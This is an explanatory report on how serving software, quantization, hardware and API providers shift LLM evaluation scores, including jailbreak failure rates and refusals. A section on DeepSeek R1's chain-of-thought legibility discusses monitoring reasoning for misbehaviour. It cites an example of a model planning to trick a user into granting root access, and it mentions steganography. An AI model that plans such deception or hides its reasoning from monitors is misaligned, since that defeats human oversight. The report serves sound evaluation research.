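The largest gaps came from default settings that changed the prompt or the choice of tokens. Ollama added a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks where a text starts, to prompts that Pape and colleagues had already formatted. It did so even in the mode meant to pass prompts through unchanged. LMDeploy also added one for DeepSeek. The problem didn't affect Qwen3 4B because its prompt format doesn't use this token.

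Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Engines typically divide a positive logit by the penalty, so a repeated token's logit of 22 would fall to 20. Greedy decoding would then choose a new token with a logit of 21 instead. The penalty can make mathematical solutions worse, because they have to use the same numbers and symbols many times.

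Pape and colleagues removed these defaults one at a time. The table gives the points gained each time.

| Default removed | Model | Engine | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra token | Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| Extra token | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Ollama | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| Extra token | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | LMDeploy | +4.70 | 0 |
| Repetition penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama | +1.67 | +2.02 |
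| Repetition penalty | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Ollama | +11.67 | +1.52 |

Removing the extra token brought DeepSeek on LMDeploy to 78.24% on GSM8K, level with llama.cpp and SGLang. On Ollama, DeepSeek's two gains add up to 19 points, more than its gap to the reference, so the two effects probably overlap. Llama's two gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly its gap to the reference.

A difference of 16.6 points can arise when an evaluator runs the engines with their default settings. An evaluator who knows about these defaults can correct them, so the difference isn't unavoidable.

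### Numerical effects

Smaller differences remain after an evaluator has corrected the defaults, because engines do the arithmetic in different ways. Pape and colleagues examined four of them:

- Prefix caching stores the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of the additions. Turning caching off raised DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp.
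- CUDA graphs record a series of GPU operations and replay them as a unit to save time. Turning them off raised Llama's GPQA-Diamond score by 1.52 points on SGLang and lowered DeepSeek's by 1.52 on vLLM.
- Two tokens can have exactly the same logit in a 16-bit format. The reference always takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy takes whichever its parallel calculation happens to return. Making LMDeploy follow the reference's rule lowered DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.54 points and left Llama's unchanged.
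- llama.cpp and Ollama add up intermediate results in the 32-bit format even when the weights have 16 bits, so they round differently from an engine that uses 16 bits throughout.

None of these effects consistently raised or lowered scores, and no engine was best in all 20 pairings. The reference engine had the best average rank but came first outright in only seven.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found much smaller differences on a larger test. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 examples from six benchmarks. Their baseline setup used vLLM on eight H100 GPUs, and they changed one part of it at a time.

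| Change from the baseline | Examples whose score changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (same setup run again) | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| transformers instead of vLLM | 2.8% | +0.08 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 | 2.7% | +0.14 |

The size of the test explains much of the contrast. If a change in the arithmetic is as likely to turn a wrong answer right as a right answer wrong, the difference in accuracy between two setups has a standard error of

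√(f / N)

where f is the share of examples whose score changes and N is the number of examples. With f at 2.8%, the standard error is 0.1 points on 25,282 examples but 1.2 points on GPQA-Diamond's 198. For a reasoning model whose score changes on 20% of the questions, it would be 3.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, about the size of the gaps that Pape and colleagues found there.

Adding prompts reduces the error caused by the engine's rounding, but repeating the same prompts doesn't, because the engine can round the same way every time. If a hidden default pushes most answers in one direction, however, its effect would be as large on 25,000 prompts as on 200.

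### Requests that never reach the model

An engine can also prevent the model from answering at all. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, studied tool calls, the structured requests an agent uses to run a command or open a file. The evaluation software sends the engine a list of available tools. The engine has to write the list into the prompt and later recognise a tool call in the model's output.

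Four engines handled the same request differently. Ollama rejected it for the models Phi-3 and Gemma-3, although llama.cpp ran the same weights. By default, vLLM rejected it for both models that Tang and Zheng tried. SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text.

After its request was rejected, the evaluation software retried, gave up and saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. A simple analysis would then score Gemma-3-4B at 0% for valid tool calls, although the model had never run. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, the model scored 100% on the same task.

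Tang and Zheng warn that these figures, which come from eight attempts per model, are too imprecise to rank the models. The rejections don't depend on sampling, though, and occurred on all eight attempts. In a safety test of an agent, the same mistake could make a model look perfectly safe, because a model that never runs can't misuse a tool.

### An effect on refusals

Pape and colleagues also tested whether the engine affects safety. They ran Llama and DeepSeek on JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Llama resisted nearly all the adversarial prompts. DeepSeek's failure rate differed by 8.9 percentage points between its best and worst engines. On vLLM, the failure rate was 51.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds.

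On 100 requests, 8.9 points is about nine changed outcomes, and this is the gap between the highest and lowest of six engines. If any two engines gave different outcomes on 20 of the 100 requests, with neither tending to be safer, that gap would still average about eight points. The result shows that the engine can change the measured failure rate on a fixed set of prompts, but it's weak evidence that any of these engines makes DeepSeek less safe on other prompts.

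The cause of the gap is also unclear, because Pape and colleagues traced the effects of defaults and arithmetic only on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. If hidden defaults caused most of it, the gap would probably persist on a larger test.

In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner reports that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security evaluations sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two setups. One used transformers on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, and the other used vLLM on an H100. Because both the engine and the GPU changed, the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

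### Changing only the hardware

The GPU usually affects scores less than the engine does. When Pape and colleagues repeated their GSM8K test on an L40 instead of an H100, no engine's score moved by more than one point for either model they tested. The largest gap between engines was 17.2 points.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) compared chips from different manufacturers, all running vLLM. For seven models at temperature zero, accuracy on NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points. The rate at which models made up answers differed by up to 2.58 points, but it also differed by 2.38 points for the same model between two servers with the same NVIDIA chips.

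DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. At temperature zero, it made up answers to 14.38% of the questions designed to detect fabrication on the AMD servers, but only 6.35% on the NVIDIA servers. Roig suspects the software, because the AMD servers ran a vLLM version about two months older. The anomaly also disappeared with longer documents. An evaluator who recorded the chip type and "vLLM", but not the vLLM version, would probably have blamed the chip for the difference.

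A model's text can change substantially with little effect on its scores. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compares a small model's outputs on each of two NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation, with the same requests and a batch-invariant server. About 58% of the outputs had different tokens, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point, and all nine rechecked conclusions stayed the same.

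Evaluators who spread their runs over different GPUs will see some of this variation in their error bars. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Qwen3-14B's GPQA-Diamond scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on one type of GPU and 6.8 on a mixture. To remove the variation, every chip must calculate in the same fixed order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) introduces a method that does this for a model's linear layers, which contain its main matrix multiplications. With this method, those layers give bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

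### Quantization

Quantization changes the weights, so it can have a systematic effect even if the engine and GPU stay the same. Kübler and colleagues distinguished this effect from harmless changes by counting how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. If quantization causes no real loss of accuracy, the two counts should be about equal.

One 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B changed the score on 8.7% of the examples without lowering accuracy. Another kept the original weights but used 8 bits for the attention calculation and the stored results from earlier tokens. It changed 9.0% of the scores, but about 1,240 answers became wrong and only 1,040 became right. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. A version with 4-bit weights lost 1.73 points.

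The software that runs a model can make quantization look much more harmful than it is. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% when run on vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original. Kübler and colleagues attribute most of this drop to a probable bug in vLLM, because a spot check with the transformers library showed a much smaller loss.

Accuracy tests can miss changes in refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for 4-bit quantization. Under llama.cpp's 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, the refusal rate never changed by more than 2.7 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled a sample of the outputs without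 overturning any of the nine findings.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave 400 adversarial prompts to Llama 3.2 3B with greedy decoding. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit version with 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content more often than the original (24.2% compared with 18.0%).

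Kaya checked whether these shifts exceeded the usual instability of individual labels. In the test with supplied openings, 8-bit versions of three models changed the label on 3% to 10% of the prompts but moved the overall rates by no more than 1.2 points, which is consistent with no effect. The 4-bit shifts were much larger.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have had the same effect. Quantization changes each weight slightly, and these changes form a pattern. Shuffling the pattern, or replacing it with random noise of the same size, produced shifts that averaged close to zero. Reversing the real pattern reversed the direction of the shift, and scaling it changed the shift roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on how a particular version rounds the weights, not just on how many bits it uses. Q4_K_M, which rounds them differently, had no significant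 effect on either model.

This may help explain why studies of quantization disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often after AWQ quantization, while Kaya found that a different 4-bit version complied less often. The studies also used different prompts and judges, so their results don't contradict each other. But the description "4-bit Llama 3.2 3B" is too imprecise to predict even the direction of the change. Both studies cover only small models, with at most about seven billion parameters.

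### How often papers name the engine

Readers can allow for these effects only if they know which software an evaluator used. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to identify 9,018 in which researchers had run open-weight models that generate text.

Of these papers, 2,257 had no link to code or a project page, and only 820 of those (36%) named the engine. The other 1,437, about one in six of all the relevant papers, had neither the engine's name nor a link to code where a reader could look for it.

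A link to code often didn't show which software version was used. Of 6,098 GitHub repositories, 460 had disappeared or contained no code, and another 1,778 had no file listing the software they needed. The other 3,860 had one, but it might not specify a version. The counts are approximate because a language model did the sorting. When the researchers checked 50 papers at each stage by hand, they agreed with the model on 88% to 96% of them.

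## Do different providers of the same model give the same results?

An evaluator who tests a model through a provider chooses the model's name and a few settings, and the provider decides the rest. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that providers can make under the same model name. They can quantize or fine-tune the model, add safety layers, rewrite prompts, change default sampling settings or pass requests to a related version. Providers also differ in how they handle tool calls and in the size of the context window, the most text a model can take in. Any of these differences can change a failure rate.

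| What the provider changes | Possible effect on a safety test |
|---|---|
| Precision | A 4-bit version refuses more or less often than the original |
| Output limit | The reply stops before the harmful part, or before a late refusal |
| Context window | A long prompt loses some of its text, or the provider rejects it |
| Chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the reply) | The model misreads where its instructions end |
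| Tool-call parser | An agent's command comes back as plain text and never runs |
| Default settings | An evaluator who leaves out top-p gets the provider's value |
| Safety filter | A separate classifier blocks a request that the model would have answered |

Some of these differences come from the inference engine, but a provider's customers usually can't inspect the engine or correct its defaults. They may not notice a fault, either. Li and colleagues found services that reported a failed request as a success and returned an empty reply. An evaluation can count these empty replies as safe, as it can replies cut short by a token limit.

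### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched an index that measures how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each provider preserves. A year earlier, it had compared providers of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, with 32 runs for each provider. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) called some of the differences surprising.

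For the new index, Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, following the developer's recommended setup. It runs the same three tests on the reference and on each endpoint (one provider's service for one model). At launch, the tests were 500 tool-calling tasks with three repeats, 250 hard science questions with ten repeats, and 25 questions about long documents with ten repeats. The index is the average of an endpoint's three scores, each as a percentage of the reference's score on the same test.

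Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. With 1,500 attempts on each side, chance can't explain a 15-point gap. Artificial Analysis attributes it to differences in how providers read and format tool calls. Because the index averages three tests, it partly hides such a fault. An endpoint that scored 22% on tool calling but matched the reference on the other two tests would have an index of 86%.

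Output limits were the main problem for another model, GLM-5.2. The endpoints with the strictest limits cut the model off while it was still reasoning, and scored half the reference's result or less on the science questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. That result is for the model's April release, which Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* now marks as deprecated in favour of a later one.

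An endpoint is at parity with the reference if the 95% confidence interval for its index, which allows for random error in both the endpoint's and the reference's results, includes 100%. Parity therefore means that the test found no significant difference, which is more likely with few repeats because the interval is wider. If s is the standard deviation between repeats, the interval around an average extends 2.5s either way with three repeats, 0.7s with ten and 0.4s with 25. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes an update that raised the long-document test from ten repeats to 25. The update also corrected the answers to two of the test's 25 questions and changed the judge, so old and new scores on that test aren't directly comparable.

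By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 providers, ten of which scored between 97% and 104% of the reference. The table shows seven of the 15, with the average cost per task in the company's general test suite.

| Provider | Percentage of reference | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | $0.35 |
| CoreWeave | 100% | $0.07 |
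| Crusoe | 100% | $0.12 |
| Microsoft Azure | 97% | $0.35 |
| Cerebras | 92% | $0.76 |
| Together AI | 81% | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78% | $0.21 |

CoreWeave, the cheapest of the 15 providers, matched the reference, and Cerebras, the most expensive, scored 92%. Amazon Bedrock had the highest score, although in an earlier test Epoch AI's effort setting had failed to reach it through OpenRouter. Either Amazon has fixed the fault since then, or the fault affected only requests sent through OpenRouter.

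The index probably makes providers look more different than they would on ordinary requests, because Artificial Analysis chose hard questions that separate endpoints well. But it uses the highest reasoning level and the largest output limit that each endpoint supports, so a customer who accepts the defaults could get worse results. The reference is also a single host. For one model, Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to patch the engine's tool-call parser before using it as the reference.

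### Seven routes to one DeepSeek model

Providers of the same model can have similar accuracy even when their copies choose tokens with different probabilities. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Flash on DeepSeek's own interface and on six other providers, three of them reached through OpenRouter. On one pass through GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, scores ranged from 69.7% to 74.7%, a gap of ten questions. Each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the test found no clear difference in accuracy.

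Wu and colleagues then used 12 short prompts that asked the model to pick a digit from a small set, sometimes with stated odds. They sent each prompt 50 times to every route at temperature 1 and compared the answers with the probabilities reported by DeepSeek. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i on the reference and qᵢ is its probability on the tested route. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the reference picks each of two digits half the time, a D of 0.12 means the tested route picks one of them about 74% of the time, and a D of 0.57 means it does so about 97% of the time.

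The table shows the average divergence, corrected for sampling error, and the results on Terminal-Bench, where an agent attempted each of 89 command-line tasks once per route.

| Route | Divergence | Terminal-Bench tasks passed | Tasks ending in an error or timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | 0.00 | 53.9% | 22 |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 51.7% | 23 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 37.1% | 48 |
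| Ark | 0.16 | 59.6% | 14 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 42.7% | 32 |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 58.4% | 22 |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 50.6% | 26 |

All six outside providers differed significantly from the reference on the digit prompts. This doesn't show that they served a worse model, and the size of the divergence had almost no relationship to the Terminal-Bench scores. The cause could be as simple as a different top-p setting, which the study's records don't include. But a failure rate also depends on how likely the model is to pick particular words. If a provider's settings can change how often a model picks a 7, they might also change how often it picks the first word of a refusal, and a test like GPQA-Diamond could easily miss this. Wu and colleagues did not test refusals.

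Timeouts explain much of DigitalOcean's low Terminal-Bench score, since 47 of its 56 failed tasks ran out of time. It passed 82.6% of the shortest quarter of the tasks but only 13.6% of the longest quarter, while five other routes averaged 76.5% and 28.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional large deviations from the reference do more damage in long tasks, and DigitalOcean showed the largest such deviations when each route generated 20 texts of 500 tokens. But they say they can't separate this effect from the timeouts, and slow service alone could account for most of the pattern. In a safety test, a slow provider could make an agent look harmless by leaving it too little time to finish a harmful task.

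### Good on one task, poor on another

*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider that does well on one task also does well on others. The researchers sent requests for six open-weight models through a router, but fixed the provider each time and turned off switching to others. The main tests were GSM8K, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and HumanEval, with 100 to 150 questions each.

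Many providers of the same model scored nearly the same. The clearest exception was one provider's version of Llama 3.3 70B, which was close to the others on knowledge questions but far below them on multi-step reasoning. An evaluator who tested that provider only on MMLU would have missed the difference. On a smaller set of mathematics questions, accuracy for the same model ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 providers.

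More expensive providers tended to respond faster but were not noticeably more accurate. Within each combination of model and test, the typical correlation with price was −0.61 for response time and 0.05 for accuracy. Providers that advertised the same quantization could also differ sharply in accuracy, so neither price nor advertised quantization can replace testing.

He et al. repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. For each model and task, they selected the cheapest provider that was within five points of the most accurate one and available more than 90% of the time. The selection changed in 4 of 17 cases by the second round and in 2 of 18 by the third. The usual causes were changes in availability, rate limits and providers leaving the market, although accuracy sometimes fell too. These counts don't measure how often a provider's model changed. With 150 questions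 and scores around 90%, the difference between two providers has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone can move a provider into or out of the five-point range.

A provider that passes a check can also get worse before the next one. In a simulation where this could happen at any time, He and colleagues compared different intervals between checks. When checks were 100 rounds apart, 3.7% of requests went to a provider below the required quality, compared with 38.6% when checks were 1,600 rounds apart.

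### Why a router can defeat a large sample

An evaluator who uses a router without choosing a provider measures a mixture. If the router sends a share wₖ of the requests to provider k, the expected failure rate is

R = Σₖ wₖ R(cₖ)

where R(cₖ) is the failure rate on provider k. More outputs bring the estimate closer to R, but R itself changes whenever the shares change.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts at provider A and 10% at provider B. On Monday, an evaluator runs a baseline. The router sends 90% of the requests to A, and the measured failure rate is about 2.8%. On Tuesday, the evaluator adds a system prompt that has no effect. Provider A is overloaded, so the router sends it only 20% of the requests, and the measured failure rate is about 8.4%. With 10,000 outputs each day, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points. The system prompt falsely appears to triple the failure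 rate, and the large sample makes that result look certain.

Routers usually choose providers for a reason, such as price, speed or availability, so the mixture of providers can differ between the two days. The comparison would be fair if the router assigned every request at random with fixed shares. In data from late 2025, Li and colleagues found that 77.1% of default routing configurations on one service prioritized performance. Demand on that service peaked in mid-afternoon and was lowest between six and eight in the morning. A router that selects for speed could therefore choose different providers for a morning baseline and an afternoon treatment. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the service, which has an interest in showing that routing is useful, but this finding also describes a difficulty for its customers.

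The evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the provider and disabling the fallback, as He and colleagues did. Alternating baseline and treatment requests also helps, because changes in routing then affect both roughly equally. Neither step controls what happens inside the provider, which may have many servers.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Closed models can have the same problem even when customers buy them directly from the developer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and also sells it through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

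Starting on August 5, one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. On Anthropic's own service, it affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change to how Anthropic balanced the load between servers. The share for the same model peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

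Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request reached a wrong server, later requests from the same user were likely to go there too. Repeated runs therefore can't be assumed to be independent. An evaluator's outputs could have come mostly from faulty servers or entirely from healthy ones, and the spread among those outputs would not have shown that the other case was possible.

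Another fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English prompts. The third came from a bug in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's TPU chips. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some batch sizes it could miss the most probable one. In the earlier example where refusal leads by two logits, losing the refusal token would raise the chance of compliance at temperature 1 from 12% to 100%. Anthropic confirmed this fault only for Claude Haiku 3.5 and does not report any effect on refusals.

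In December 2024, Anthropic found a related problem in which its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, so customers who requested greedy decoding did not always get it.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that bugs caused all of these problems. Its own evaluations failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside evaluator, with fewer outputs and no view of the servers, would have been less likely to notice. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. Anyone who tested Sonnet 4 at the end of August and again in October could have mistaken the repair for a change in the model.

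### Programming interfaces and chatbots

Most evaluators use a programming interface rather than the chatbots that most of the public uses. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts from nine benchmarks through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, repeating each prompt five times. To limit other differences, they submitted the paired requests within seconds of each other, opened a new chat every time, and switched off memory and, where possible, tools such as web search.

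Models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the APIs than through the chatbots. The APIs were also more consistent: two runs agreed on 96.9% of items, compared with 94.8% for the chatbots. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the average gap between API and chatbot was 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API.

The gap between the API and the chatbot could also reverse a ranking. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chatbot (90.8% to 93.9%).

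Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behavior through the programming interface by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. This made the interface about as inconsistent as the chatbots, but for the five systems with a known prompt, the average absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and top-p on two of the benchmarks had no significant effect either. The gap may come from parts of the product that outsiders can't control, or the companies may run slightly different versions of the model in the chatbot and the programming interface, which Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out.

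### Evidence on safety behavior

The largest gap that Wang and colleagues found was in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used 100 posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, each paired with a version that reverses who was at fault. A model that sides with the writer both times is being sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on avoiding sycophancy in the chatbot than through the programming interface, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode scored 19.0 points lower. A test through the programming interface would therefore have understated how sycophantic both chatbots were.

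For harmful requests, the difference can go the other way. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 failed far less often on claude.ai than through the programming interface. The two results don't conflict, because they come from different models and measure different behavior. Together they show that chatbots are neither always safer nor always less safe than the programming interface.

Evidence about the providers of open-weight models is less direct, because none of the studies measured refusals. The Endpoint Accuracy Index and He and colleagues measured ability, while Wu and colleagues measured ability and the odds of picking a digit. Good results on such tests are weak evidence about safety, because Kadadekar found quantized models that kept the quality of their ordinary answers while refusing far fewer harmful requests. A provider that used one of those models could plausibly match the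 reference model's score on the index. Conversely, an endpoint that scores badly only because it mishandles tool calls may refuse harmful questions as often as the reference does. The choice of provider has already led to a dispute over one published safety finding, about whether DeepSeek R1's written reasoning is legible.

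## Has a change of provider overturned a published safety finding?

A published finding about DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, did not hold when the test was rerun through another provider. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reported that R1's chain of thought was often unreadable. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to perfectly coherent text in their final answers. Claude models were more legible.

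### Why unreadable reasoning matters

Some developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this monitoring among the company's layers of defence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that plans to trick a user into granting it root access (full control of the computer). A monitor can flag such a plan only if the plan is readable to it.

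Jose's results suggested that monitoring could fail when it was most needed, because reasoning became less legible as questions got harder. The unreadable text also seemed to help the model answer correctly, since accuracy fell by 53% when Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold. His abstract mentions several possible explanations, all of which concern the model rather than the host: steganography (hiding information in other text), vestigial tokens, and side effects of training.

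### One experiment on two hosts

Jose's public code and saved results show that he tested R1 on the first 100 questions of GPQA-Diamond, removing the answer choices to make them harder. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored each chain of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for less readable text. Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter. His configuration allowed two providers, Targon and Nebius, but every request went to Targon.

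In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the experiment with the same code but a different provider, Novita. Nostalgebraist had often used R1 through OpenRouter and usually found its reasoning fluent, but badly configured hosts sometimes produced "token soup", text that looks like tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Jose's examples looked like this too.

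By the time of the rerun, only Novita and Azure still offered R1 on OpenRouter. A first attempt used both, but Azure's replies often had no final answer, apparently because R1 ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so the final rerun used only Novita. The table compares the final rerun's results with Jose's saved data and with the figures in his paper.

| Measure | Targon, as published | Targon, from saved data | Novita |
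|---|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.30 | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Standard deviation | 2.13 | 2.135 | 0.755 |
| Score of 3 or more | 70% | 79.3% | 33% |
| Score of 5 or more | 45% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Score of 7 or more | 29.4% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | – | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | – | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | – | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita output scored above 5, and only three scored exactly 5. The faults GPT-4o listed in those three were syntax errors, repetition and convoluted chemical names, not gibberish.

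Chance can't explain the difference in legibility. The means differ by two points, and the standard error of that difference would be only 0.23 even if the three outputs for each question carried no more information than one.

The saved data reproduce the published mean and standard deviation, but not the percentages at each threshold. The blogger could not match those percentages to any of the runs in Jose's repository, and they remain unexplained. The rerun also has a small inconsistency, since three outputs out of 300 would be 1%, not 0.5%. Neither problem affects the conclusion, because Targon's figures are far higher than Novita's in both versions.

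### Using accuracy to identify the faulty host

The difference in legibility doesn't show which host was faulty, because Novita could have been running a damaged copy of R1 that happened to write more clearly. To rule this out, nostalgebraist compared the two hosts' answers and found that Novita's were better. A configuration fault is much more likely to make a model worse at science questions than better, so Novita's copy was probably closer to the model that DeepSeek released.

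The rise in correct answers, from 36.6% to 40.5%, is weak evidence for this, because with about 300 outputs per host the 3.9-point difference has a standard error of up to four points. The 11.5-point fall in incorrect answers is more convincing, at about three standard errors. Most of that fall was offset by a rise in partially correct answers.

The rerun also included a separate comparison on the questions where Targon's reasoning had an average illegibility of 7 or more. On these, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the questions were selected for Targon's bad outputs. Some of those outputs may have been bad by chance, so a second batch from Targon might also have done better. Novita's error rate was also much higher on these questions than on the whole set, so they were harder than average. This is consistent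 with Jose's finding that R1 became less legible on harder questions, at least on Targon.

Jose had tried to avoid bad hosts by using OpenRouter's labels. He recalled that the providers labeled as running a quantized R1 gave readable reasoning, and that the others fairly consistently gave unreadable reasoning. But his configuration requested Targon as "targon/fp8", which apparently means an 8-bit version, and Novita's version is also 8-bit, so the number of bits can't explain the difference.

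The label "fp8" specifies only a number format. Two hosts that use it can round the weights differently, use different precision in the rest of the calculation, format the prompt differently or have different bugs. Their accuracy can therefore differ, as it did for the two 8-bit versions of Llama that Kübler and colleagues tested. Comparing the hosts' answers doesn't require knowing these details, but it can't identify the fault.

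### How strong is the inference?

The best reference would have been DeepSeek's own service, but it no longer offered R1. The rerun therefore shows that Novita's version was better than Targon's, but does not show that it matched the original. Someone with enough hardware could still run the official weights, as Artificial Analysis does for its provider index, but R1 is very large. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) could not fit it on their eight GPUs, so they used a provider, Fireworks AI.

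The two tests were also about six months apart. Jose's saved run is from October 14, 2025, and nostalgebraist published the rerun on April 19, 2026. Targon's fault may have been temporary, and Novita may have had the same fault in October. The judge could also have changed, because both experiments used GPT-4o through an API. But a change in the judge can't explain the whole difference, because the Targon transcripts contain obvious gibberish and nostalgebraist saw none in Novita's.

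Sampling settings are another possible cause. Jose noted that a low temperature also makes R1's reasoning more legible. If Novita used a lower temperature than the code requested, or removed unlikely tokens before each draw, its text could have been more legible even if both hosts had sound copies of the weights. In that case, Targon would not have been faulty, but the illegibility would still have depended on the configuration.

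Jose also reported that final answers were perfectly coherent, which is harder to explain with a faulty host. A host that produces random tokens should sometimes garble the final answer too, and the blogger had seen this happen on other badly configured hosts. Length may explain part of the difference, because a chain of thought is usually much longer than the answer and gives an occasional fault more chances to appear, but the rerun didn't test this.

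Two other studies support the view that R1's reasoning is normally readable. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the legibility of chains of thought from five models on difficult tests, including GPQA-Diamond. R1's average legibility was 99.2%, and no chain of thought from any model scored below 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings covered only reasoning that led to correct answers. This could have excluded some gibberish, since 42 of the 60 least legible Targon outputs led to incorrect answers. But the other 18 make up about a tenth of Targon's correct and partially correct answers. If R1 had been this illegible in their tests, some of the reasoning behind correct answers should have scored very low.

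Roytburg and colleagues gave weaker models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. R1 ranked third of 12 models by how much its reasoning helped. Random words would be unlikely to help this much, although the test included only problems that all the stronger models had solved.

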